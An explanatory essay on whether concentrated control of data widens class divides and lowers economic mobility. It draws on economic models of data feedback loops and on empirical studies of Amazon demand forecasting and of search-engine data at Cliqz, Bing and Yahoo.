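# Data concentration, the class divide and economic mobility

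## The claim and its terms

Data concentration means that a few firms control most of the useful data in a market. The owner of a large search engine holds records of what hundreds of millions of people look up, and a card network holds records of what they buy. Economists, sociologists and competition authorities have argued since the early 2010s about how this control affects the distribution of income. Many ordinary firms also use data. Groh (2026), in *Data and Inequality*, cites an estimate that by 2015 roughly three-quarters of manufacturing plants in the United States used some form of predictive analytics, which is software that forecasts from past records. Far fewer firms have very large collections of data and the computers and staff to process and analyze them.

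The claim about class is that this control widens the gap between richer and poorer families and makes it harder to cross. Firms that hold the data can predict better than their rivals what customers will buy, what supplies will cost and which borrowers will repay, so they earn more. The extra money goes to shareholders and a fairly small group of well-paid employees. Those households spend part of it on their children's schooling, housing and early careers, and the children of other families fall behind.

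Cheng (2020), in *Economic properties of data and the monopolistic tendencies of data economy*, a United Nations working paper, makes a cautious version of the claim, warning that the shift to a data economy, if governments mismanage it, could increase inequality in an already very unequal world. Cheng allows that everyone might end up better off, but worries about how the gains would be divided.

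### Four links

The claim is a chain with four links:

1. Control of data, storage and analysts gives a firm an advantage over its rivals.
2. The firm turns the advantage into profit and higher pay.
3. The profit and pay reach some households and not others.
4. Children inherit the difference.

Each link can fail while the other three hold. For example, an airline with ten years of booking records might find that the oldest nine add almost nothing to its forecasts, in which case control of data brings little advantage. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, a theoretical paper, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) find that a firm with little data can stay stuck because it earns little, produces little and so records little. In the same model, though, each extra piece of data helps less in the long run, because forecast error cannot fall below zero and some events are random however much a firm knows.

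A firm can also have a real advantage but give much of the benefit away, either because competition forces it to cut prices or because it offers a free app in exchange for users' data. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that counting what Americans get in exchange for their data would have raised measured U.S. national output by 3 to 6 percent in each year from 2003 to 2018. Presumably some of that value went to users without appearing in anyone's profit or pay. Wages are harder to predict. In Groh's model, a wider spread of data among firms raises wages throughout the economy if labor and capital (machines, buildings) are hard to swap for each other. Groh reports knowing of no earlier study of how data of this kind affects the incomes of labor and capital, so the theory is very new.

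The remaining links depend on who owns shares, who gets hired and what a country does for its children. If every household had an equal stake in the data-rich firms and an equal chance of a job there, the firms' profits would benefit all households equally. A country with strong public schools and a heavy inheritance tax could have many rich shareholders whose children do no better than anyone else's.

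If each of the four links has a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). In practice each link holds to some degree, and these degrees multiply in much the same way. If a large advantage raises pay only slightly, and the raise is spread fairly evenly across households, it will have little effect on anyone's children.

### What data is

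Veldkamp and Chung define data as digitized information in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*. A narrower definition works better for the claim about class: digitized information that someone can use to predict something, such as demand, costs or whether a borrower will repay.

A corner shop's till records that the shop sold forty bags of rice on Friday, the day after payday. That record is data because it helps the shop predict sales on the next payday weekend. The rice is *rival*, since a bag that one family eats is gone. The record is *nonrival*, which means that many people can use it at once without using it up. The shop can plan its orders from it while the wholesaler plans deliveries and a bank considers the shop's loan. Jones and Tonetti (2019) make the same contrast with a kilogram of rice in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. The record is also *excludable*, which means that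 whoever holds it can keep others from using it, here with a password on the till.

Exclusion is a matter of degree. Cheng points out that a firm may restrict access to one data set while the same information is available in another. The card company sees the same Friday purchases, and a loyalty app may too, so a wholesaler without the shop's password might still learn nearly everything in the record. Whether a data set gives its owner an advantage therefore depends on how many other sources allow the same prediction.

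Jones and Tonetti separate data from ideas, which they define as instructions for making something. The shopkeeper's recipe for rice pudding is an idea. A cook who quits can take the recipe to the next job, but won't have memorized five years of till records. Jones and Tonetti's own example is engineers, who carry know-how from one employer to another, whereas companies can encrypt a large data set and monitor who opens it. Anyone can read about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, but the driving records a car company uses to train its software stay inside the company. This difference bears directly on class because latecomers have a chance to catch up when methods spread, but not when companies keep the data to themselves.

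Land is scarce partly because two farmers cannot plant the same field, but many firms can use the same data at once. When few firms hold data, it is because of the cost of collecting it, privacy law, or the firms' choice to keep it. Jones and Tonetti argue that a firm may hoard data because it fears being displaced by a competitor with the same data, even where the public would gain from wider use.

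### Many users, few sales

Market share is a firm's portion of the sales in a market, while data concentration is about who holds the useful information. The two often go together because a firm collects data as it makes sales. But a free navigation app with hardly any revenue may have better data on a city's traffic than any car maker does, and a vegetable trader who takes only cash might make most of the sales in a small town and keep almost no records.

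This problem arose in European competition law in 2014, when Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp. WhatsApp had 600 million users and sold no advertising (European Commission, 2014). Its sales were too low to give the Commission original jurisdiction over the deal, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*. Three national authorities would have reviewed the deal separately, but Facebook asked the Commission for a single review.

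The Commission considered data concentration only insofar as it might hamper competition in online advertising. It cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, partly because Facebook did not have exclusive control of much of the user data that advertisers value. The competition-law scholar Inge Graef objected that the Commission should also have asked how having more data helps a company attract and keep users. In 2016 Facebook began linking accounts on the two services. The next year the Commission fined it €110 million for providing misleading information about the takeover, but held that the clearance would have stood even with the accounts linked (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

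WhatsApp is an imperfect example because its users' data was still partly a prospect in 2014, when the Commission wrote that Facebook might start collecting it. Still, a regulator ranking companies by sales would have put WhatsApp near the bottom, and Facebook plainly valued it more highly than that.

### Three meanings of class

Economists who study mobility usually use "class" to mean income groups, such as the poorest fifth or richest tenth of households. An older usage divides people into those who live off what they own and those who live off their work. Groh's model has a version of this division, with workers who supply labor, capital owners who rent out equipment, and entrepreneurs who run the firms and receive the profits. Whether owners of data differ from other owners of capital is a separate question.

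Sociologists and media scholars have added a third meaning, in which a person's class depends on their relation to data. danah boyd and Kate Crawford, writing mainly about academic research, distinguished the "Big Data rich" from the "Big Data poor". According to the summary in *The Big Data Divide* (Andrejevic, 2014), the rich are companies and universities that can generate large data sets or afford to buy and store them, while the poor lack the data, expertise and processing power. boyd and Crawford also noted that the division could perpetuate itself, because wealthy universities can pay for access and their students are the most likely to be invited to work inside the big social media companies. *The Big Data rich and the Big Data poor* (Metzler, 2016) later applied the phrase to the gap between large companies and scholars in general.

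The media theorist Lev Manovich described three "data classes": people who produce data, on purpose or by leaving digital traces; people who have the means to collect it; and people who have the expertise to analyze it. Nearly everyone with a phone is a producer, so we can infer little about a person's prospects from that label alone. Collectors are fewer, and analysts fewer still. But analysts need not own anything, and a data scientist at an advertising company belongs to the smallest class while living on a salary.

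Economists have begun to build similar groups into their models. *Heterogeneous Agents in the Data Economy* (2025), a short theoretical paper, divides people into data users and data providers. In its model, users pay providers, and the users who are best at investing in data gain the most from it. Much of the sociological writing starts from the complaint that users pay too little or nothing.

Andrejevic thought that possession of data was only part of the divide. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, had called for people to have access to the data that their devices and social networks hold about them. Andrejevic agreed that this was reasonable but gave two reasons why it would leave the divide in place. A news service predicts what a reader will like by comparing her with everyone who has similar interests, so a reader who has only her own history cannot make that comparison. Even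 if she obtained everyone else's history, she would lack the storage and computing power to use it.

Andrejevic also sees a divide between those who sort people and those who are sorted. Companies look for unexpected patterns and use them in decisions about credit, jobs, health care and college admission. The predictions concern large groups, but the decisions affect individuals, so a bank may refuse someone a loan because of a forecast that is only a probability. Andrejevic concludes that informed consent loses most of its meaning here, because people cannot agree in advance to a use that the company has not yet discovered. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning with traditional bureaucracy and describe each as "an engine of classification", though their categories differ greatly.

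Andrejevic's own evidence is about attitudes. In a national survey in Australia, 59 percent of respondents felt that websites collect too much information about users, and 95 percent supported a law that would let people refuse tracking. He interprets people's continued use of these services as a sign that they feel powerless, rather than the common reading that they don't care. He may well be right, but a feeling of powerlessness is weak evidence that sorting has lowered anyone's income. The phrase "data divide" is also used for people who hardly appear in the data others rely on. Their problem is different. A lender may turn them away because it knows too little about them.

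The boldest of these accounts comes from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, who describe a new occupational class, the "coding elite". In their view, it draws its power from technical control over the digital means of production and from the labor of a "cybertariat" of marginalized or unpaid workers. *How is digitization changing work?* replies that software has changed work for everyone, even truck drivers, whose vehicles are full of sensors, but that social scientists conclude too quickly from this that "coders rule us". The truck example supports the reply, because programmers write the software that scores the driver, but the driver's boss uses the score.

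The three meanings of class can place the same person in different positions. The data scientist has a high income, works for a living and stands near the top of Manovich's scheme. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in the same advertising company is in a small way an owner, has a modest income and can analyze none of its data. A ride-hailing driver ranks low on all three. For the claim about mobility, a person's relation to data matters to the extent that it leads to a lasting difference in income or wealth, and none of these accounts measures that.

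### Absolute and relative mobility

Absolute mobility is the share of people who earn more than their parents did at the same age, after inflation. Relative mobility is how weakly a child's place in the income ranking depends on the parents' place. To illustrate the difference, suppose that at age 35 the Rivera parents earned $40,000 and the Holt parents earned $120,000, in today's money.

Suppose that at the same age the Riveras' daughter earns $60,000 and the Holts' son earns $180,000. Both earn more than their parents did, so absolute mobility is 100 percent, but the Holts are still ahead. Two families are too few to measure relative mobility. Across many such pairs, it would be low if the richer family's child nearly always came out ahead, and high if the poorer family's child did so about half the time.

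Suppose instead that the daughter earns $100,000 and the son $90,000. Only one of them earns more than their parents did, so absolute mobility falls to 50 percent, even though the two families have swapped places in the income ranking.

When both children did better than their parents, the gap between the families also grew, from $80,000 to $120,000, and nobody's rank changed. Cheng's case, in which the data economy benefits everyone but divides its gains unevenly, could likewise widen the class divide while leaving absolute mobility high. Whether it also lowered relative mobility would depend on what the extra $40,000 buys the next generation of Holts.

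## How having data helps a firm collect more

A lead in data would have little effect on anyone's income if it disappeared quickly. The main reason to think it can grow is the *data feedback loop*, in which more data improves a product, the better product attracts more customers, and the customers generate more data. Economists modeled such loops well before big data became a popular topic. Veldkamp and Chung point to work from 2005 onward in which production reveals information about the business cycle and firms use it to invest more wisely. In those models the information was a public good, so every firm learned from a boom at the same time. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model the information is private. Only the firm that makes a sale learns from it, unless the firm sells the records, so firms can diverge.

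### One turn of the loop

Suppose that a company sells iced tea and has to decide how sweet to make it. The sweetness that customers like best drifts from month to month, and the company never observes it directly. There are also one-off shocks, such as a heat wave, that no record of past sales could have predicted. In the model, the quality of the tea equals a ceiling minus the square of the company's miss, so a miss twice as large costs four times as much quality. (The tea is only an illustration. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave open whether a firm is predicting demand, staffing needs or delivery routes.)

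One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The company sells tea, and the sales leave records. Each record is a noisy clue to the sweetness customers will want next month.
2. The records sharpen the company's forecast, and it sets the sweetness to match.
3. Smaller misses make the tea better on average, so each bottle earns more.
4. Because each bottle earns more, the company rents more equipment and bottles more tea, which leaves more records.

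The strength of the last step depends on how quickly the returns to extra equipment diminish. In the model, output equals capital raised to a power α that is less than one. A company that cared only about this month's profit would then produce in proportion to quality raised to the power α/(1 − α). Farboodi and Veldkamp set α at 0.4 for the United States. At that value, such a company would bottle about 6.6 percent more tea if its tea were 10 percent better, and would therefore collect about 6.6 percent more records. A company that also thinks about next month bottles somewhat more, because the extra bottles bring extra data.

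### Why data wears out

The model sums up everything a firm has learned in one number, the *precision* of its forecast, written Ω (omega). Precision is one divided by the average squared error, so a firm with small errors has a high Ω. If the firm neither buys nor sells data, its precision next period is

Ω(next) = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²θ) + n/σ²ε

where

- Ω is the firm's precision now;
- ρ (rho) is how persistent the target is: at 1 it starts each period where it left off, and at 0 its last position is no guide at all;
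- σ²θ is the variance of the target's drift, meaning how far it tends to move in one period;
- n is the number of data points the firm gains this period;
- σ²ε is the variance of the noise in a single data point.

The fraction ρ²/Ω is the firm's current squared error, carried forward. The drift adds to that error, and one divided by the total is the precision the old data still provides. The last term adds the precision from the new data.

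With illustrative values of ρ = 1, σ²θ = 0.1 and σ²ε = 1, a firm that starts at a precision of 1 and gains one data point a period moves to 1.91, then 2.60, then 3.07. Its precision settles at 3.7, where the amount lost to drift each period equals the amount the new data point adds. The table compares this firm with firms that gain ten and a hundred data points a period.

| Data points gained per period | Precision where the firm settles | Average squared error | Share of precision lost each period |
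|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 10 | 16.2 | 0.06 | 62% |
| 100 | 109.2 | 0.01 | 92% |

Ten times the data gives about 4.4 times the precision, because a better-informed firm loses a larger share of its knowledge each period. When a bus moves one stop, someone who knew its position to the meter loses nearly all of that information, while someone who knew only its neighborhood loses little. The share lost is 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²θΩ), which rises with the firm's precision, Ω.

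The quality of the tea depends on the squared error, not directly on precision. Going from one data point to ten reduces the squared error by 0.21. Going from ten to a hundred takes ninety more points but reduces it by only about 0.05.

How fast data loses value also depends on what the firm is predicting. Farboodi and Veldkamp contrast consumers' locations and tastes, which change slowly, with stock market orders, which change very fast. Old records protect an established firm much better when it is predicting locations and tastes.

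### The data-poor trap

The table holds the flow of data fixed, but in the full model that flow depends on sales, which depend on the forecast. Farboodi and Veldkamp model one new firm with little data entering an industry where every other firm is already in a steady state. Under certain conditions, the new firm's knowledge grows along an S-shaped curve. The flat bottom of the curve is the trap, where a data-poor firm stays stuck. Further up, each addition to its knowledge raises sales enough to bring in a larger addition, and the firm grows fast. Near the top, depreciation offsets the additions and growth stops.

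Firms on such a curve do not stay mid-sized for long, so the model produces many small, data-poor firms and a group of large ones. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest that data may be one source of this split in firm sizes, but they leave measuring its contribution to later work.

The trap does not always arise. The proof of the S-shape requires α below one half, a price for goods high enough to make better quality profitable, a low cost of reorganizing the firm around data (new computer systems, workers with other skills), and a technical limit on how fast the value of extra knowledge falls. When there is a great deal of learnable uncertainty, knowledge grows fastest at the beginning, presumably because the first few records resolve so much of it. A firm can also build knowledge faster by buying data, if the owners are willing to sell.

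The trap mainly affects firms that enter late. If every firm in an industry starts with little data, good products are scarce and expensive, so all the firms have a strong reason to produce, and they learn quickly. A latecomer has less reason to produce, because its rivals have already filled the market with good products at low prices.

Some indirect evidence comes from the United States, where fewer people start companies than a few decades ago. Veldkamp and Chung cite research by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute the decline in business dynamism mainly to knowledge spreading less from the largest firms to the smallest. Data leaks out of firms less easily than technology does, so Veldkamp and Chung suggest that the growing importance of data could explain why knowledge spreads less. This is a conjecture, and other changes could also have slowed the spread.

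### Paying to get started

A new firm may have to lose money before it can earn any. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that if a firm with no data would make goods too poor to sell at a profit, it must expect a loss in at least one period before it can expect a profit. It can buy data, or sell poor goods and learn from the complaints, but either way it loses money at first. They compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days before becoming very profitable.

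The accounts make such a firm look worse than it is, because accounting rules let a firm count data as an asset if it bought the data, but not if it collected the data itself. An investor who reads only the accounts sees losses and few assets, even if the data the firm has collected is valuable.

Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, used a closely related model to study whether small newcomers can beat large incumbents. They start with an industry of identical incumbents that get few data points from each unit they sell, then add new firms that have no data and almost no capital but collect much more data from each sale. At first the newcomers sell goods of random quality and lose money. The incumbents anticipate the competition and cut investment, and their market value drops at once. For a while the industry produces less and prices rise. Then the newcomers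 learn, expand and overtake the incumbents, provided they can finance the early losses. Overtaking takes less time in fast-changing markets, where the incumbents' old data becomes outdated.

So a small firm with good data collection and patient investors can escape the trap, and initial size matters less than one might expect. But the same paper also suggests that data favors the largest firms. It first sets up its model to reproduce the sizes of U.S. firms in 2016, sorted into twelve groups, with no firm using data. When it then lets every firm collect data equally well, the very largest firms become substantially larger. Most of the other numbers in the model were chosen for convenience, so this result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

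### Cheaper money for large firms

How much a newcomer pays for finance may depend on the data investors hold. *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) starts from the shift of American business toward large firms. Over about three decades, the share of U.S. employment at firms with fewer than 100 workers fell from 40 to 35 percent, while the share at firms with more than 1,000 rose from a quarter to about a third.

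In their explanation, an investor has limited computing power and must choose which companies to study. A large, old company has published years of accounts and sold many products, so there is plenty to analyze. A small, young one has a short record, so faster computers are of little help in studying it. The investor also gains more from studying the large company because it makes up more of the portfolio. As computers improve, forecasts of the large company's earnings improve most, its shares become less risky, and investors pay more for them. Its *cost of capital*, the gap between what investors expect a share to pay out and what they pay for it, falls. The company can then expand more cheaply, which creates more data for investors to study.

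Begenau and colleagues found no lasting trend in the gap in earnings volatility between large and small firms. This is evidence against the rival explanation that small firms have become riskier compared with large ones, so an explanation based on information remains possible.

They then simulated one large and one small firm, letting investors' computing power grow by 36.8 percent a year, in line with processor speeds. The large firm's cost of capital fell from about half of its expected earnings per share to about 1 percent. When both firms entered in 1980, the large one grew 32 percentage points a year faster than the small one over the first five years. When both entered in 2000, when investors had far more computing power, the gap was 53 points.

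The actual gaps were much smaller. Among U.S. companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts, sales at the largest quarter of firms in each industry grew 1.4 percentage points a year faster than at the smaller half before 1980, and 2.4 points faster from 1980 to 2007. The gap in total asset growth widened from 2.1 to 8.2 points. The model gets the direction right but greatly overstates the size of the gaps, and Begenau and colleagues conclude only that data is a force with some potential. They also note that venture capital has replaced share sales for many young firms, which would weaken the effect. In the simulation, the small firm also catches up eventually, once it has built up a long enough record.

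### Where the loop runs out

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, diminishing returns eventually outweigh the feedback loop. Data alone could keep an economy growing forever only if perfect knowledge of the next period made infinite output possible and nothing that matters for production were truly random. Neither condition is plausible. If everyone knew exactly what tomorrow's customers wanted, firms could at best produce today what they would otherwise have produced tomorrow.

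They also calculate how much data had already raised output in the United States. With no data at all, gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) would have been 12 percent lower in 2003 and 22 percent lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30 percent higher in 2003 but only 12 percent higher in 2018. If that is right, the possible gain from more data shrank by more than half in fifteen years. These figures come from the model, but Veldkamp and Chung also describe a study of Amazon's forecasts in which some kinds of additional data did not help.

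If extra data helps less and less, smaller firms should eventually catch up. *Data and Markets* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) compares this with the theory that poor countries should catch up with rich ones because extra capital does more where it is scarce. Many poor countries have not caught up, and economists still argue about why. The paper concludes that data may explain how a firm first got ahead, but that if the firm stays far ahead for decades, something else, such as market power, is likely to be at work. This somewhat weakens the claim about class. A temporary lead can still make a founder's family rich for generations, but it would be misleading to blame data for all the staying power of today's largest companies.

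Data can keep growth going, however, if firms use it for research and development, because each discovery permanently raises quality. The loop will therefore reach a limit at a company that uses its data to set the sweetness of its tea, but may not at one that uses its data to invent new products.

### Free apps and missing output

Customers get something for their data, because a firm that values the records from a sale will accept a lower price to make the sale. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that if data is valuable enough, a firm may choose to produce even at a price of zero. They explain free apps this way and call the exchange *barter*.

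Most barter for data is partial, with customers giving up data in exchange for a discount rather than a free product. *Data and Markets* gives the example of Whole Foods, a U.S. grocery chain that Amazon owns, where customers get 5 or 10 percent off if they link their purchases to their Amazon accounts. The store learns what sells even from shoppers who pay cash.

Official statistics record the money customers pay but not the value of the data they also give the firm. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate this missing value at 3 to 6 percent of U.S. GDP, and it roughly doubled between 2003 and 2018. They first measured the precision of listed U.S. companies' sales forecasts by comparing them with actual sales. They used this and other economic data to fit their model to the U.S. economy. Then they removed one year's worth of new data from a typical firm in the model and calculated how much less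 the firm would be worth. That loss, as a share of GDP, is the value of the data that customers provided that year.

Forecasts could also have become more accurate because business had become calmer. Farboodi and Veldkamp checked this and found that companies' earnings had, if anything, become more volatile. I worry more about how much of the estimate concerns the future.

In 2003, the first-year benefit was only about a tenth of the total, and the rest is gains the model projects for later years. The calculation also treats the whole economy as one typical firm, so it estimates the data's value but doesn't show which firms hold the data.

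### Efficiency and who gains

Farboodi and Veldkamp add households to the model and find that, once the economy settles, it collects the right amount of data. A planner who wanted to make households as well off as possible, and who could also get data only through sales, would choose the same output and the same amount of data. This holds despite the feedback loop and even though many firms can use the same data.

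The result depends on what the model leaves out. Every firm is too small to affect prices, which rules out a few dominant companies. All households are identical and share the firms' profits, and nobody earns a wage, because firms produce with only capital and data. An extra dollar is worth the same to every household. If better forecasts added $100 million a year to an industry's profits, the outcome would be equally efficient by this standard whether a million households shared the money or ten families kept it. The claim about class concerns how that money is divided, which this standard ignores.

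The outcome is also inefficient when one firm's data harms other firms. The iced tea company might use its records to aim advertisements at a rival's customers instead of improving the tea, which Farboodi and Veldkamp call business stealing. In the extreme case, the gains and losses cancel out and data does not improve the average quality of goods, but each firm still collects it because it would lose customers if it stopped. Firms then invest too much and gather too much data. The paper does not estimate how much real data use is business stealing.

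Firms can also gain at others' expense through prices. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, find that U.S. firms' expectations have become much more accurate since the early 2000s, and that the improvement is closely linked to firm size. In their model, better information makes firms more productive, but it also helps them charge different customers different prices, so a firm's gain from data no longer matches society's. A household that owns no shares may pay a higher price without receiving any of the profit.

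## How much extra data is worth

The feedback loop makes a large firm larger only if extra data noticeably improves the product and customers respond to the improvement. Economists have measured both steps, mainly in online retail and web search. Search is a likely place to find a strong loop, because Google handles about 90 percent of searches worldwide and each click is a clue to which page the searcher wanted.

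### Longer histories and more products

Amazon forecasts demand for its products every week, and its ordering software uses the forecasts to buy stock. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) compared about five years of these forecasts with actual sales in 36 product lines, including books, shoes and electronics. All four authors worked for Amazon, two of them as contractors. The paper tested whether forecasts improve when Amazon has sold a product for longer, and when it sells more products of the same kind.

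In their benchmark model, no amount of data can remove some of the error. The rest shrinks in proportion to

1/√T + 1/√N

where T is the number of weeks of history for the product and N is the number of products in its category. Going from one week of history to 52 cuts the first term from 1 to about 0.14. Another 52 weeks only brings it down to about 0.10.

Bajari and colleagues counted the 30 percent of Amazon's forecasts with the largest errors in each product line as big misses. In a sample of 6,079 electronics products, those with about four years of history or more were 34 percentage points less likely to have a big miss than those with 20 weeks or fewer. But Amazon was also improving its forecasting methods during those years, which may explain part of the gap. When they allowed for differences between calendar weeks, the gap shrank to about 5 points. They think the true effect lies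 between these two estimates.

Adding more products made no difference in most product lines, though it helped where a category had very few products to begin with. In electronics, the largest categories had slightly more large forecast errors. The forecasting team said it does not train its models on all the data and often sees a growing range of products as an engineering problem.

These results imply a limit on how far ahead a big retailer can get. A rival that stocks the same umbrella can build a useful sales history for it in a year or two. When a new umbrella comes out, Amazon has no history for it either. In many of Amazon's product lines, at least half of the products enter or leave in a given year.

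The study provides less evidence about sales volume, which drives the loop in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. In the model of Bajari and colleagues, a shop that sells a hundred umbrellas a week makes the same percentage error as one that sells ten, but they derived this from their assumptions and did not measure it.

### Common and rare searches

A search engine needs a history for each *query*, the words someone types, just as a retailer needs one for each product. Queries far outnumber products. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) found 4.8 billion different queries in the logs of a single search engine.

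Popular queries, such as "facebook.com", get better results partly because they are easier to answer. To account for this, Di He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, followed thousands of queries that were fairly new to two search engines and went on to gather 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within a year. Over the first 1,000 clicks, the *click-through rate*, the share of searches that lead to a click, rose by about 2 percentage points. Across all queries, the gap between rare and popular ones was about ten times as large, probably mostly because popular queries are easier.

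A gain of 2 percentage points in click-through rate may matter more than it seems. The rate on rare queries was about 70 percent at both engines. He et al. suggest imagining a new engine that reaches 60 percent with standard methods. Most of the competition would then take place between 60 and 70 percent, and a gain of 2 or 3 points would be 20 to 30 percent of that range.

He and colleagues also showed that a search engine can use one query's history to answer another. People who type "sink won't drain" and "water stuck in sink" click on similar pages, so the engine can treat the two queries as one. Grouping 1.1 billion rare queries this way left about a tenth as many distinct needs. The more data an engine has, the more of these links it can find.

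He and colleagues thought they could not run the ideal experiment, which would give a search engine more or less data on the same queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* In April 2020 Cliqz sorted a week of queries from its German users by popularity.

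| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per query that week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 with the same algorithm and index of web pages, but twelve different amounts of data on past clicks, from all of it down to 0.1 percent. For 493 of the queries, human assessors rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them.

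For the three most popular groups of queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of Cliqz's data. For the two least popular groups, which made up 74 percent of searches, quality was much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Assessors also rated results from Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Cliqz did about as well as Google on popular queries. Google's results were only slightly worse on rare queries than on popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

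The way Cliqz removed data may exaggerate the gains on rare queries. To simulate having 90 percent of the data, it multiplied each count of past clicks by 0.9 and rounded down. A link with ten clicks kept nine, but a link with one click lost its only record. Deleting a random tenth of the records would have kept that click nine times out of ten.

The 74 percent figure also depends on the size of the search engine. A query that one Cliqz user typed in a week might have come up hundreds of times at Google. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that queries searched fewer than 100 times in a year made up 38.7 percent of all searches on Bing.

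Allcott and colleagues also estimated what more data would do for Bing. They took 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record in the previous year and followed them for the next twelve months. To separate the effect of data from other changes, such as fading interest in a news story, they counted only changes in the click-through rate that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. Each doubling of the searches for a query raised the share of users who clicked on the top result by roughly half a percentage point. They predict that this share would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if Bing had Google's data. They consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it needs strong assumptions and extends a pattern found in new queries to popular ones.

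### Personal histories and borrowed suggestions

Data about the person searching may make data about the query more useful. In *Data Network Effects*, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) studied about 80 million Yahoo searches by about 29 million users in the summer of 2010. They measured quality by how often a search ended with a click on the top result. For queries that started at 25 percent, this rate rose by about 8 percentage points after 10,000 searches when the users had long search histories, but by 4.8 points when they had short ones.

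A likely reason is that a click reveals more when the engine knows something about who made it. If someone who often looks up football scores searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a page about the Jacksonville team, the engine can show that page to other football fans and the car maker's page to everyone else.

Schaefer and Sapi did not assign histories to users at random, so the two sets of queries may have differed in other ways. They also mention that Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that search results did not get worse when companies kept personal data for less time. Still, in the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they warn that studying each kind of data separately may understate the advantage of scale.

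A small firm can also pay a larger one for its predictions. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company bought some of its suggestions from the country's leading search engine through an *application programming interface* (API), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. In 2021 the company randomly divided about 2.4 million users into two groups and stopped showing one group the search engine's suggestions for 108 days.

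Users in that group clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less often. The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks but about 4 percent by the end. It also shrank more on queries for which the company had collected more data of its own, so the company seems to have been catching up. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on the leader's suggestions helps a small firm at first but may slow the growth of its own data. They could not separate the value of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, because the API delivers finished suggestions.

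### Do users respond to better results?

The loop also depends on whether better results bring in more users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in the United States with 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom searched mostly on Google. They asked some to choose a search engine and paid others to try a different one.

Only 1.2 percent of the Google users who had to choose a search engine without being paid picked Bing. When researchers offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those who switched stayed with Bing after the payments ended. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Researchers offered another group $10 to switch for two days and did not remind them to switch back. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had accepted were still using Bing, some because they liked it and others because they forgot or did not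 bother to change.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to try it, by reversing the order of its search results. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to rule out chance, though the data is consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues used the experiment and the Bing logs to simulate several policies for the U.S. desktop market. In the simulation, Google starts with 88.9 percent of users.

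| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | 87.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Users know how good both engines are and switch freely | 75.7% |

Sharing data does little because few Google users would find out that Bing had improved. Even if users knew how good both engines were and switched freely, sharing data would reduce Google's market share by less than half a percentage point more. The feedback loop is also weak in the simulation. When a policy moves users from Google to Bing, the extra data Bing collects from them adds only about 1 percent to the shift.

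Participants in the experiment were better educated and had higher incomes than most Americans, and phone users may behave differently. Allcott and colleagues reran the simulation with the strongest response to quality that their data allows. Data sharing then had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than getting people to try Bing.

### Why small and large gains can both be real

Klein and colleagues' findings seem to favor data sharing, while Allcott and colleagues' findings suggest it would achieve little. Much of the difference comes from the size of the firm that receives the data. Suppose one person in a million searches for a particular plumbing part each week. A search engine with a million users receives the query about once a week, one with 10 million receives it ten times, and one with 100 million receives it a hundred times. The smallest engine has almost no data on the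 query and would gain a great deal from the largest one's records. The middle one already has a fair amount, so it would gain less. Cliqz was like the smallest engine, and Bing is closer to the middle one.

Even the smallest search engine would see about a thousand searches a week for a query that one person in a thousand types each week. That is probably enough data, since He and colleagues found that learning slows after about a thousand clicks. In the formula that Allcott and colleagues fitted to new queries, however, popular queries improve at about the same rate with every doubling of data. If Klein and colleagues are right that popular queries stop improving early, the formula overstates what Bing would gain on them.

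Better results also do not attract users who never compare search engines. Even if Cliqz had answered rare queries as well as Google, it might still have had few users. Klein and colleagues therefore call data sharing necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. The payments keep many people from trying Bing, so they may protect Google's profits more than its lead in data does. Google's shareholders benefit either way, but if the payments matter more, giving rivals the data would do little to reduce those profits.

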